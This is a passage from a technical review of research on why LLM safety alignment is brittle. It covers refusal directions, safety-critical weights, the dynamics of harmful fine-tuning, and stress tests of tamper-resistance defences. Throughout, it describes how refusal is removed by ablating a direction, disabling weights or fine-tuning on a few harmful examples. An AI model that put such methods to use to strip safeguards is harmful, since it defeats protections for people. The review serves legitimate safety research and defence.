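Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2-Chat for weights that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. About 3% of the weights fit this description. Disabling them raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90% and left most of the models' general ability intact.

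This is an intervention, so it shows that the models needed those weights to refuse. But the success rate may be too high, because every answer without a typical refusal phrase counted as a success.

Wei and colleagues suggest that refusal is easy to remove because so few weights support it. But keeping those weights fixed helped only when the amount of fine-tuning was small, which suggests that the small number of weights is not the full explanation. They conclude that training may create new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

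A separate group, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), repeated this kind of search on newer models with a different measure of importance in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*. Disturbing the 1% of weights ranked most important in Llama-3-8B raised the attack success rate from 15.3% to 59.1%, while disturbing a random 1% raised it only to 15.6%. Many of the important weights were in the middle layers in ordinary models, but they were mostly in the late layers in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their components for each token.

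In this study, freezing the important weights did protect refusal. The models lost no more than 1% of their safety after 1,000 steps of ordinary instruction tuning. This is consistent with the earlier result, because Wei and colleagues were testing attacks. Harmful examples reinforce any change that makes the model comply, including changes to weights the defender left unfrozen. Ordinary examples mostly damage refusal by accident, so freezing the right weights may be enough to protect it.

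The best-known result concerns activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer of a model. In Llama-2-7B, each list has 4,096 numbers. A *direction* is a fixed pattern across such a list. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found one direction in each model tested that controlled refusal. Suppressing it stopped the models from refusing most of a set of 100 harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. Because the researchers intervened both ways, this is some of the strongest causal evidence in the field.

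According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, later work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that whole families of directions can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models recognize harmful requests separately from deciding whether to refuse them, so a model can answer a request while still recognizing it as harmful.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each category had its own direction, but strengthening or weakening any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. The proposed explanation is that all the categories share a core of refusal, with additions specific to each.

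Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied how safety training creates refusal. They trained a small model on an artificial language, which gave them full control over what it had seen. Each input combined a task with an object, because "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". The three methods of safety training they studied each made only small changes to the weights, which moved unsafe inputs towards the *null space* of certain layers, the set of inputs that a layer's weight matrix turns into zero. Safe inputs passed through much as before.

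The artificial-language result is experimental, since the researchers ran the safety training themselves. For real models, they compared the pretrained and chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, and found that safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters in the chat versions. That is only a correlation, and the chat versions differ from the pretrained ones in much more than safety training. The study also deals mainly with jailbreak prompts. A later small change could probably cancel an earlier one, but that is an inference.

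### Evidence against a separate safety region

Several defences assume that safety occupies its own region of the weights, which a provider could shield from fine-tuning. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and found no such region.

They started from the alignment update, the difference between a model's pretrained and aligned weights, and took the directions in which it had changed the weights most. If these directions are specific to safety, they should matter for harmful fine-tuning and hardly at all for learning maths. The researchers fine-tuned each aligned model on about 4,000 harmful examples and, separately, on 20,000 maths problems. They then kept only part of each update:

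$$\tilde{\Delta} = U_k U_k^{\top}\,\Delta$$

Δ is the full fine-tuning update, and the columns of *Uₖ* are the *k* chosen directions. The product keeps the part of Δ that lies along those directions and discards the rest. For comparison, the researchers did the same with directions picked at random from the alignment update. With half of the directions kept, the results for two of the models were:

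| Part of the update kept | Qwen2.5-1.5B: maths accuracy | Qwen2.5-1.5B: harm score (1–5) | Llama-2-7B: maths accuracy | Llama-2-7B: harm score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 1.55 | 0.20 | 1.74 |
| Random half | 0.53 | 1.78 | 0.25 | 2.09 |
| Strongest half | 0.55 | 1.92 | 0.26 | 2.61 |
| All | 0.61 | 2.09 | 0.30 | 3.41 |

The strongest alignment directions made both kinds of fine-tuning more effective. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are simply the directions in which any change to the weights has a large effect. They also trained models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful data, then tried to remove the harmful part of the update, but this reduced maths accuracy along with harmfulness.

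The paper's conclusion slightly oversimplifies the results for Llama-2-7B. The strongest half of the alignment directions carried about 52% of the harmful update's effect, compared with 21% for the random half. For maths, the shares were about 60% and 50%. Safety and general learning clearly overlap in this model, but the alignment directions seem to matter more for harm than for maths. This comparison is rough because the maths figures are rounded.

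The rest of the study is correlational. The researchers measured how much the main directions of different updates overlapped. The alignment and harmful updates never had the largest overlap, and the update from harmless maths training often overlapped more with the harmful update than the alignment update did. Similarly, the activations for two sets of harmful prompts were not always closer to each other than to the activations for maths problems.

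Ponkshe and colleagues say that their finding is compatible with the finding that a single direction controls refusal. A direction can control refusal in a finished model even if further training can change refusal in other ways and the direction itself changes during that training. They tested only linear structure, so safety could still occupy a separate region with a more complicated shape.

Defenders who shield a region from harmful updates also block some useful learning. Qi, Wu and colleagues had success freezing individual weights, which suggests that this loss can be small when the fine-tuning data is ordinary.

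### How the damage builds up

Most studies compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed the weights during training on harmless data. They first defined a "danger direction" by training a copy of the model on unsafe answers and recording how its weights changed. A "safety direction" came from a copy with extra safety training. At each step *t* they measured how far the model had moved along each direction:

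$$p(t) = \langle \theta_t - \theta_0,\ \hat{V} \rangle$$

The first term is the total change in the weights since the start, *V̂* is the direction scaled to length one, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product.

The main run used LoRA to train Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly for ten epochs, and refusal weakened in two phases. In the first phase, the model moved quickly along the danger direction, from 0 to about 6, but its safety score (another model's rating of its answers, where higher is safer) fell only from about 5 to 4. In the second, the movement slowed, but the score fell from 4 to below 1. Safety seems to have declined only slightly until the drift reached a certain point, and then quickly.

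Llama-2-7B-Chat also showed two phases, while Llama-3.1-8B declined more evenly when trained on Alpaca. In all six combinations of model and dataset, movement along the danger direction kept increasing and movement along the safety direction stayed near zero.

Drift along the danger direction is correlated with the decline in safety. When the researchers moved a model's weights along that direction, the model became less safe, so the direction does affect safety. But the weights also changed in other ways during these runs, and the test doesn't show that drift along this direction caused the decline.

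Wang and colleagues ranked harmless examples by how strongly each was predicted to push the model's weights in an unsafe direction, then divided them by rank into five groups of 1,000 and trained a separate model on each. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the attack success rate was 71.3% after training on the riskiest group and 2.6% after training on the least risky. In 10 of 12 settings, the rate fell with each step from the riskiest group to the least risky. The study by He instead ranked examples by their similarity to known harmful ones. On the same data, one version of that ranking put the groups in the wrong order, with an attack success rate of 9.6% for the group it ranked riskiest and 25.6% for the one it ranked safest.

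The damage started slowly in these runs, whereas Qi and Panda's team saw harmless data do most of its damage in the first ten steps. The learning rate may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues chose a very low one for LoRA, 0.000005, to get smooth curves, and in Qi and Panda's study, warming up the learning rate prevented most of the damage. So a sudden early loss of refusal may be avoidable, but refusal can still decline gradually if training goes on long enough.

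### How quickly refusal comes back

The single safety example that restored refusal in *Safety at One Shot* came from a set of 256 candidates. Zhang, He and colleagues trained damaged models on it for ten epochs. The attack success rates, first for models trained on 100 harmful examples, were:

| Model | Original | After harmful training | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
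| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

All three models ended up refusing more than they had originally. Models repaired this way after training on useful tasks kept almost all of what they had learned, so the repair didn't simply make them refuse everything. The method also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 after harmless fine-tuning had raised its success rate to 12.4%, although OpenAI's service required ten examples.

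To explain the recovery, the researchers analysed the gradients from safety examples. Most of the signal lay in a few directions, and the main ones pointed almost exactly opposite to the gradients from harmful data. They demonstrated the recovery with an intervention, but their explanation for it rests on a correlation.

In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weights without erasing it. They calculated a model's penalty (the same negative logarithm as in the training objective) on each item in a set of harmful content, before and after fine-tuning on Dolly. The two sets of penalties were highly correlated, with coefficients from 0.77 to 0.995 across six models. On ordinary data, the coefficients were 0.55 or less.

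This is weak evidence for the claim, because a correlation measures whether the same items stay relatively unlikely, not how unlikely they are. If fine-tuning reduced the penalty by the same amount on every item, the correlation would be 1, even if the model had become far more likely to produce all of them.

Bach and colleagues' repair experiment is more informative. They adjusted the fine-tuned weights to make harmful content less likely while limiting the effect on the user's task. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1 8B on Dolly had raised the share of harmful answers from 1.4% to 25.5%, and the repair lowered it to 3.0%. But when they forced the answers to start with a few non-refusing tokens, 63.0% were still harmful after the repair, compared with 78.4% before it and 47.4% for the original model. The repair mostly restored the refusing openings, and the original model had little protection beyond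 those either.

### Which results rest on interventions

The studies differ in how much of their evidence is causal, and most of them are about older models:

| Study | What the researchers only measured | What they changed | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi, Panda and colleagues | Divergence and gradients at each token | Opening words, training objective | 2024 |
| Wei and colleagues | Importance of each weight | Disabled or froze weights | 2023 |
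| Arditi and colleagues | – | Strength of one direction | 2024 |
| Jain and colleagues | Clusters in Llama models | Safety training of a small model | 2024 |
| Ponkshe and colleagues | Overlap between updates | Part of the update kept | 2024 |
| Bach and colleagues | Correlation of penalties | Repair of the weights | 2024 |
| Zhang, He and colleagues | Directions of gradients | One added safety example | 2025 |
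| Wang and colleagues | Drift during training | Choice of training data | 2025 |
| Qi, Wu and colleagues | Location of important weights | Disturbed or froze weights | 2025 |

Six of the nine studies, including those that provide the main evidence for shallow alignment and for a single refusal direction, used only models from 2023 and 2024. Developers have had time to respond to those findings, for instance by training models to recover from the harmful opening of a response, so the figures may not hold for current models.

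### Erased or only bypassed?

Fine-tuning might erase the changes that safety training made to the weights, or it might only bypass them, so that they remain but no longer determine the model's answer.

The most direct evidence for bypassing comes from an experiment by Wei and colleagues. They froze the weights they had identified as most important for refusal, and fine-tuning still made the models stop refusing. This conclusion depends on their having identified the right weights, and they tested only two Llama 2 models.

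Pretraining could also explain fast recovery, which researchers often treat as further evidence for bypassing. Pretraining teaches a model a lot about harmful requests and how people refuse them. The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to only 2.1% of requests when given the opening words of a refusal to continue. One safety example might therefore be enough to teach a damaged model to refuse, even if none of its original safety training had survived.

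Qi, Wu and colleagues found that models with little safety training can learn to refuse quickly. Updating 1% of the weights for 100 steps cut attack success rates by more than half. That is more training than Zhang, He and colleagues needed, though the two studies used different models and methods. A fairer test would be to train a damaged model and a purely pretrained one on the same single example. If the damaged model recovered much faster, something from its safety training must have survived.

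The evidence from activations has the same weakness. Fine-tuned models can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but they may have learned to do this in pretraining. A short fine-tuning run seems to preserve the model's knowledge of which requests are harmful but break the link between that knowledge and refusal. Very long runs probably erase some knowledge, as Guo's run on 5,000 examples suggests.

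Whether the knowledge survives fine-tuning matters more to a hosting provider than to an attacker. If it does, the provider can repair a customer's model in minutes with a single example. An attacker who deliberately removed refusal from an open-weight model has no reason to restore it.

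## Mathematical accounts of why little data is enough

A theory of harmful fine-tuning should explain why a few gradient steps can make a model stop refusing requests that do not appear in the fine-tuning data. One approach calculates how a single step on one example affects the model's response to a different request. A second treats training as data compression, and a third studies how the training path curves.

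### The effect of one gradient step

Let *r* be the probability that a model refuses a particular harmful request. The log-odds of refusing are:

$$z = \log\frac{r}{1-r}$$

A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and 0.99 has log-odds of about 4.6.

Now suppose the model takes one step of plain gradient descent on a different example, with penalty *L*. The step changes the weights by −η∇*L*, where η is the learning rate and ∇*L* is the gradient. If the change is small, *z* changes by roughly its own gradient multiplied by the change in the weights:

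$$\Delta z_{\text{test}} \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla z_{\text{test}},\ \nabla L_{\text{train}}\rangle$$

The inner product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. It is positive if the gradients point in broadly the same direction and zero if they are at right angles.

The role of the training example is clearer if each answer is a single choice between refusing and complying. The penalty for a compliant target is then −log(1 − *r*), and its gradient is *r*∇*z*, so:

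$$\Delta z_{\text{test}} \approx -\eta\, r_{\text{train}}\,\langle \nabla z_{\text{test}},\ \nabla z_{\text{train}}\rangle$$

Training a model to comply with one request therefore makes it less likely to refuse another if refusing both depends on the same weights in the same way. If all harmful requests share a gradient direction, training on one makes the model less likely to refuse any of them. Because of the factor *r*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ, examples the model would have refused have the largest effect. This fits the experiment by Wang, Hu and colleagues, in which training on harmless instructions damaged safety more the more often the model had initially refused them.

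When a batch contains several examples, the training step follows the average of their gradients. Averaging keeps the part the gradients share and tends to cancel the parts specific to each topic. Adding examples gives a better estimate of the shared direction but doesn't make the step longer. A small dataset can therefore be enough if its examples have a lot in common, and once it is, the learning rate and the number of steps matter more than additional examples.

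Ren and Sutherland derived a more general equation in 2024. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) presents a version in which the change in a model's prediction depends on the overlap between the gradients of the training and tested requests, the model's error on the training example, and how the tested prediction responds to changes in the raw token scores. That version covers only the first token of an answer, but *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the equation to whole responses.

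### An invented example

Suppose a model refuses a request with a probability of 0.99, and each training step lowers the log-odds by 1.5. These numbers are invented:

| Steps | Log-odds of refusing | Probability of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 4 | −1.4 | 0.20 |
| 5 | −2.9 | 0.05 |

The first step makes a fifth of the total change inside the model but hardly changes the refusal rate. The refusal rate can therefore collapse suddenly even when the model changes steadily.

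Steps of this size are realistic. In the six-step run by Qi, Panda and colleagues on 100 harmful examples, the log-odds of the harmfulness rate rose per step by about 1.5 over the first two steps, 1.2 over the next two and 0.4 over the last two. The equation predicts some slowing, because *r*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ shrinks as the model stops refusing the training requests. But this is a rough check, since the rate averages over many requests and some answers that aren't refusals are not fully harmful.

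### Does the overlap exist, and does the approximation hold?

The derivation assumes that gradients overlap, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*. They trained Llama-2 on the harmless Alpaca dataset and compared the direction that improved the model on Alpaca with the direction that made harmful answers more likely and safe ones less likely. The cosine similarity was above 0.3 across many layers and epochs, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two random directions among a billion weights would typically have a similarity of about 0.00003. This is strong evidence of overlap in one model with one dataset. It doesn't show how much of the overlap concerns refusal, because Alpaca answers and harmful answers also share features such as a helpful tone.

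Several fine-tuning steps have a large combined effect only if they move the weights in similar directions. *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.87 to 0.89 between consecutive updates in ordinary fine-tuning. Optimisers that average recent gradients, such as Adam, would produce some of this similarity even if the gradients were unrelated.

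The approximation's error grows with the square of the learning rate, so large steps make it unreliable. It can also fail because the overlap between gradients can change during training. According to *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022), the overlap stays almost constant in very wide networks with suitable starting weights and very small learning rates, but these conditions are restrictive. Adam also doesn't follow the plain gradient, so an exact calculation would have to use Adam's update in place of η∇*L*.

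*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies only assumed that fine-tuning stays close to this kind of linear approximation. It shows that penalizing movement away from the starting weights can keep fine-tuning close to the approximation. An attacker, however, has no reason to add such a penalty. According to *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026), even small differences in a language model's weights can cause large differences in the loss.

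The equation also does little to predict which harmless datasets will break safety. One popular explanation is that the damage comes from a few examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues found that such examples are enough to cause the damage, but that harmless datasets without them also broke safety.

### Why a narrow set of refusals may be fragile

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, built on the one-step equation to describe how a model's overall share of safe answers, *S*, changes. If each answer is one token and training on a token affects only that token's own score, their result simplifies to:

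$$\Delta S \propto S(1-S)\left[\sum_i p_i\,(a_i - b_i)\; -\; S\sum_i a_i^2\; +\; (1-S)\sum_i b_i^2\right]$$

Here *aᵢ* is the probability of token *i* among the model's safe answers, *bᵢ* is its probability among the unsafe ones, and *pᵢ* is its frequency in the training data. The first sum is the *driving force*, which is the effect of the training data. The other two sums make up the *rebound force*, which depends only on the model's current answers.

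A model that nearly always refuses has a strong rebound force if its refusals are all alike. At *S* = 0.99, the force is about −0.99 if every refusal uses the same token, but only about −0.1 if the refusals are spread evenly over ten tokens. The two forces cancel if the training data matches the model's own answers, which may help explain why Fraser and colleagues found little damage when they trained a model on answers it had written itself.

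Huang, Chen and Dong tested the prediction about narrow refusals on pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They safety-trained versions of each model on one fixed refusal sentence, ten different refusal sentences, ordinary safe answers, or safe answers in ten styles. The versions trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster when fine-tuned on either harmful data or Alpaca, even when compared from the same starting level of safety. The researchers call this consistency evidence because they can't measure the forces directly in models of this size.

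In another experiment, researchers trained models to be safe for different lengths of time, then fine-tuned them on harmful data until they all returned to their original level of safety. When the researchers repeated the safety training, the models that had trained longer the first time became safe again faster, which suggests that some of the earlier training survived. But the researchers used the same safety data both times, so part of what survived may have been familiarity with the data's style and wording.

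### Elasticity and data compression

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that aligned models are *elastic*, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

Their argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. A program can store a token in about −log₂ *p* bits if a model gives it probability *p*, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well. Ji and colleagues treat a model as a compressor of limited size that has to handle all its training data together. A large dataset *D*₁ stands for pretraining and a much smaller *D*₂ for alignment. They then add a still smaller dataset *D*₃ and calculate how the compression of the first two changes:

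$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{d\ell} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{d\ell}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \qquad \ell = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses *D*₁ and *D*₂, and Θ means "proportional to, for large *k*". If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the alignment data's compression changes about 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in a row, where the weaker spring stretches more.

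The proof relies on the strong assumptions that all text consists of zeros and ones, that the model captures the data perfectly up to a certain length, and that the datasets are independent. It also assumes that the probabilities of different pieces of text follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few values are much larger than the rest. Ji and colleagues call this last assumption the theory's main limitation.

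A bigger problem is that the theorem compares two rates of change but doesn't show that either change is large. In the published proof, the total change for the alignment data is roughly proportional to |*D*₃|/|*D*₁|, the size of the new dataset relative to the pretraining data. For ten examples, that ratio is almost zero. The theory may explain why alignment is more fragile than pretraining, but not why ten examples are enough to remove it.

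The direction of the change is also unclear. Ji and colleagues define γ₁ and γ₂ so that a higher value should mean better compression, but they interpret an increase as worse compression.

The theorem also depends only on the size of the new dataset, not its content, so it can't explain why 100 harmful examples did about five times as much damage as 100 random harmless ones in He's experiment. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) tries to account for content by proposing that examples with large gradients are the ones that trigger the return to pretrained behaviour.

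### Experiments on elasticity

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, *resistance*, is that moving a model back towards pretraining is easier than moving it forward. They saved three versions of each model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones. Across Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B and three datasets, training backwards gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The lower loss could also mean that the earlier versions produced more predictable text, which would be easier to learn in either direction.

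The second prediction, *rebound*, is that models with more alignment training lose it faster. The researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, declined faster and ended up less safe. The initial decline was also faster in larger Qwen models (among sizes of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

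Other results don't support the claim that more safety training leaves a model less safe after an attack or ordinary fine-tuning. In the studies by Guo and Hsiung, models with more safety training were still somewhat safer after harmless fine-tuning. In the experiments by Huang, Chen and Dong, safety fell quickly to its original level no matter how long the safety training had lasted.

The prediction about model size has more support, since it agrees with the general trend Bowen and colleagues found. But that trend would also appear if larger models learned faster, even without elasticity.

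### How training can turn towards sensitive weights

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning on an unrelated task can disturb refusal even if refusal depends on only a small number of directions in the weights. A random update to a model with a billion weights would put only about a millionth of its squared length into any given set of 1,000 directions. According to the paper, this small overlap does not make refusal safe, because an update that starts at right angles to the sensitive directions can turn towards them.

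A small invented example shows how fine-tuning can damage safety even when the initial gradient doesn't change the weight that affects it. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at zero. Only *b* affects safety, and the fine-tuning loss is −*a* + *cab*, where *c* is a constant. The gradient for *b* is zero at the start, so training at first changes only *a*. After a short time *t*, *a* has grown to about *t*, the gradient for *b* is about *ct*, and *b* has reached about −*ct*²/2. If the damage to safety is λ*b*²/2, where λ is a constant, it is about λ*c*²*t*⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 16.

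The general theorem uses the *Fisher information matrix*, *F*, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to weight changes in each direction. It has three main conditions:

1. Nearly all of the sensitivity for a skill, such as refusing, lies in a few directions.
2. The fine-tuning gradient initially has almost no component in those directions, at most a small number ε.
3. The gradient turns towards those directions as training proceeds. A number γ sets the minimum strength of this effect, which the researchers call *curvature coupling*.

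Under these conditions, for short training times:

$$\left\lVert F^{1/2}P\,(\theta(t)-\theta^*)\right\rVert \ \ge\ \frac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - \varepsilon t - O(t^3)$$

θ* stands for the aligned model's weights, θ(*t*) for the weights after training time *t*, and *P* keeps only the part of the change that lies in the sensitive directions. The damage is about half the square of the left-hand side, so Springer and colleagues conclude that it grows at least as fast as *t*⁴.

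The proof of this last step has a gap. It leaves an error term that can grow with *t*³, which for short times could outweigh the *t*⁴ effect. An extra assumption might repair this. The theorem also describes smooth, continuous training, whereas real attacks can take five large steps. If the sensitive directions rotate during training, the result holds only when the coupling is stronger than an extra term from the rotation.

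Springer and colleagues call the damage "structurally inevitable" under their conditions, but a given model and dataset may not meet those conditions. In June 2026, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, all four of whom also wrote the February paper, used softer wording in an abstract that one index lists as *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*. They describe the conditions as sufficient for damage and say that protection based on the initial gradient "can fail".

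The theory is mainly about harmless data. Harmful examples directly train the model not to refuse, so their gradients overlap with the sensitive directions from the start. In that case, Springer and colleagues' analysis gives damage that grows with *t*², and the one-step equation is enough to explain the cause. Wu and colleagues' measurement suggests that even gradients from the harmless Alpaca data may overlap with harmful ones early on, although they measured a different set of directions.

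### Evidence for the curvature theory

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. They estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated it. The small sample may partly explain this, because a matrix built from one gradient per answer has at most 100 nonzero directions. The finding also doesn't show that the directions are specific to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the most influential directions matter for learning maths too.

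The researchers then calculated an overlap score, which measures how much of a model's total weight change lies in the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, datasets that made the models more harmful generally had higher scores. The exception was He's selection of 100 harmful-acting Alpaca examples, whose score was not clearly higher than those of harmless datasets. With LoRA, the score did not track harmfulness. The score also rises whenever the weights move further, and it requires the finished model, so it can't be used to identify harmful datasets before training.

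No one has tested the most distinctive parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues did not measure the curvature coupling, which they say would take too much computation, or check whether damage grows with the fourth power of training time. The theory predicts a slow start, but in the Qwen3-8B run that Wang, Zhang and colleagues followed, the weights moved quickly along the "danger direction" at first and then slowed. This doesn't refute the theory, because the danger direction may not be one of the sensitive directions and the theorem covers only the start of training.

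Some evidence supports the idea that the geometry changes during training. Guo and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning made the late layers more sensitive in ways that affected refusal. However, they also found that safety training had made the model less sensitive overall, which fits poorly with the idea that alignment is unusually sharp and brittle. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, studied gradient descent in general and found that gradients first turn away from the directions in which the training loss curves most, then towards them. Those directions may be unrelated to safety.

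### Differences between models

All of these theories have trouble with how differently models respond to the same data. Springer and colleagues' harm scores, from 1 to 5, show how large the differences can be:

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | LLaMA-3.2-3B, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
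| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| 100 harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning on a hundred maths problems made Qwen much more harmful but hardly affected LLaMA. Part of the gap may come from the learning rate, which was twice as high for Qwen. The paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but LLaMA's harmfulness score fell slightly after LoRA training on maths.

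Li and colleagues found similar differences with LoRA. After training on the same science and technology dataset, Mistral's share of unsafe answers nearly tripled and Qwen2's rose from 4.1% to 5.6%, while Llama-3's fell from 4.4% to 3.7%. Llama and Qwen models have also shown opposite patterns in tests of defences built into the weights.

Each theory has a quantity that could vary between models, such as the overlap between gradients, the ratio of pretraining to alignment data, or the strength of the curvature coupling. But a theory explains very little if it can fit any result by adjusting a number nobody has measured. The gradient overlap would be the easiest to test. Researchers could measure it in several model families before fine-tuning, predict which models will lose refusal fastest, and then fine-tune them all with the same data and settings.

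## Stress tests of defences built into the weights

A developer could try to train a model before release so that harmful fine-tuning fails or takes much longer. Researchers use the term *tamper resistance* for how well a model's safeguards survive changes to its weights or internal activity. Several groups have published methods that seemed to increase it, but most of the protection disappeared when other researchers attacked the same models with slightly different training settings.

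### Why control of the weights favours the attacker

Many defences, such as the training objective that protects the first five tokens of an answer, work only if the person doing the fine-tuning applies them. Someone who has downloaded a model can leave that objective out and switch off any content filter that came with the model. The remaining defences are those built into the weights, which the attacker can also change. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which introduces software for testing open models, concludes that there are few ways to defend such models and many ways to compromise them.

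The attacker also acts last, because the developer cannot change the weights once they are released. The attacker can study the defence, choose the data, optimiser and learning rate, and start again from a fresh copy after every failure. If a defence makes 80% of fine-tuning runs fail, and the runs are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

Refusal training leaves most of the harmful knowledge in the model, so removing the refusals takes an attacker far less training than teaching the model a new subject.

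People download open models largely to adapt them, so a defence has to block harmful fine-tuning while allowing ordinary fine-tuning. If usefulness didn't matter, a defender could get perfect tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, as Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Blocking only harmful fine-tuning is hard because both kinds change the model in similar ways. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the directions in the weights that matter most for harmful fine-tuning also matter for learning maths.

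A defence can still raise the attacker's costs. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and conclude that developers can only hope to make the process onerous. The most a defence can add is the cost of pretraining, since an attacker willing to pay for that could train a new model without safeguards. But pretraining costs vastly more than a ten-example fine-tuning job at less than $0.20, and a defence that raised the price even part of the way would stop some people.

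One objection is that a single successful attack may be enough for everyone, because the attacker can publish the modified weights and later users don't have to repeat the work. Making the attack harder helps most against people who act alone and don't share their results.

### How the main defences work

RepNoise, by Rosati and colleagues, is designed to remove the information that harmful fine-tuning builds on. It trains the model so that its internal activity in response to harmful text looks like random noise at every layer. Rosati and colleagues reported that a defended model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after an attacker had fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They acknowledged that high learning rates could break the defence.

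Booster, by Tiansheng Huang and colleagues, simulates the start of an attack. At each step of safety training, it calculates how much one step of harmful fine-tuning would reduce the model's loss on harmful answers. It then adds that reduction to the training objective, so the model moves towards weights where a harmful step has little effect.

Tamirisa's method, TAR (short for Tampering Attack Resistance), simulates longer attacks. Its objective is:

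$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}}\Big[L_{\text{TR}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta);\,D_{\text{TR}}\big)\Big]\;+\;\lambda_{\text{retain}}\;L_{\text{retain}}\big(\theta;\,D_{\text{retain}}\big)$$

θ stands for the weights that the developer will release, and attack(θ) for the same weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over a set 𝒜 of such attacks. The first loss is low if the attacked model is still safe on a harmful dataset, *D*_TR. The second is low if the released model works well on ordinary data. The two λs set the balance between them.

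At the inner level of training, TAR copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for several steps. At the outer level, it adjusts the original weights so that the copy would have ended up safer. Calculating this adjustment exactly would require tracking how every change to the original weights alters the whole simulated attack, which may not be feasible. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, computes the gradient at the shifted weights and applies it to the original ones.

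The choice of the first loss makes a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the attacker's own penalty, it rose sharply in the first few steps of a simulated attack but was low again later. They switched to rewarding high *entropy*, which means that the attacked model spreads its probability over many tokens and so produces nonsense on the dangerous subject. With this loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed from beginning to end.

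The second loss combines the usual training loss on ordinary text with a term that keeps the model's internal activity close to what it was before this stage of training. It is measured only on the model as released. Neither part of the objective trains the model to stay easy to fine-tune on ordinary tasks.

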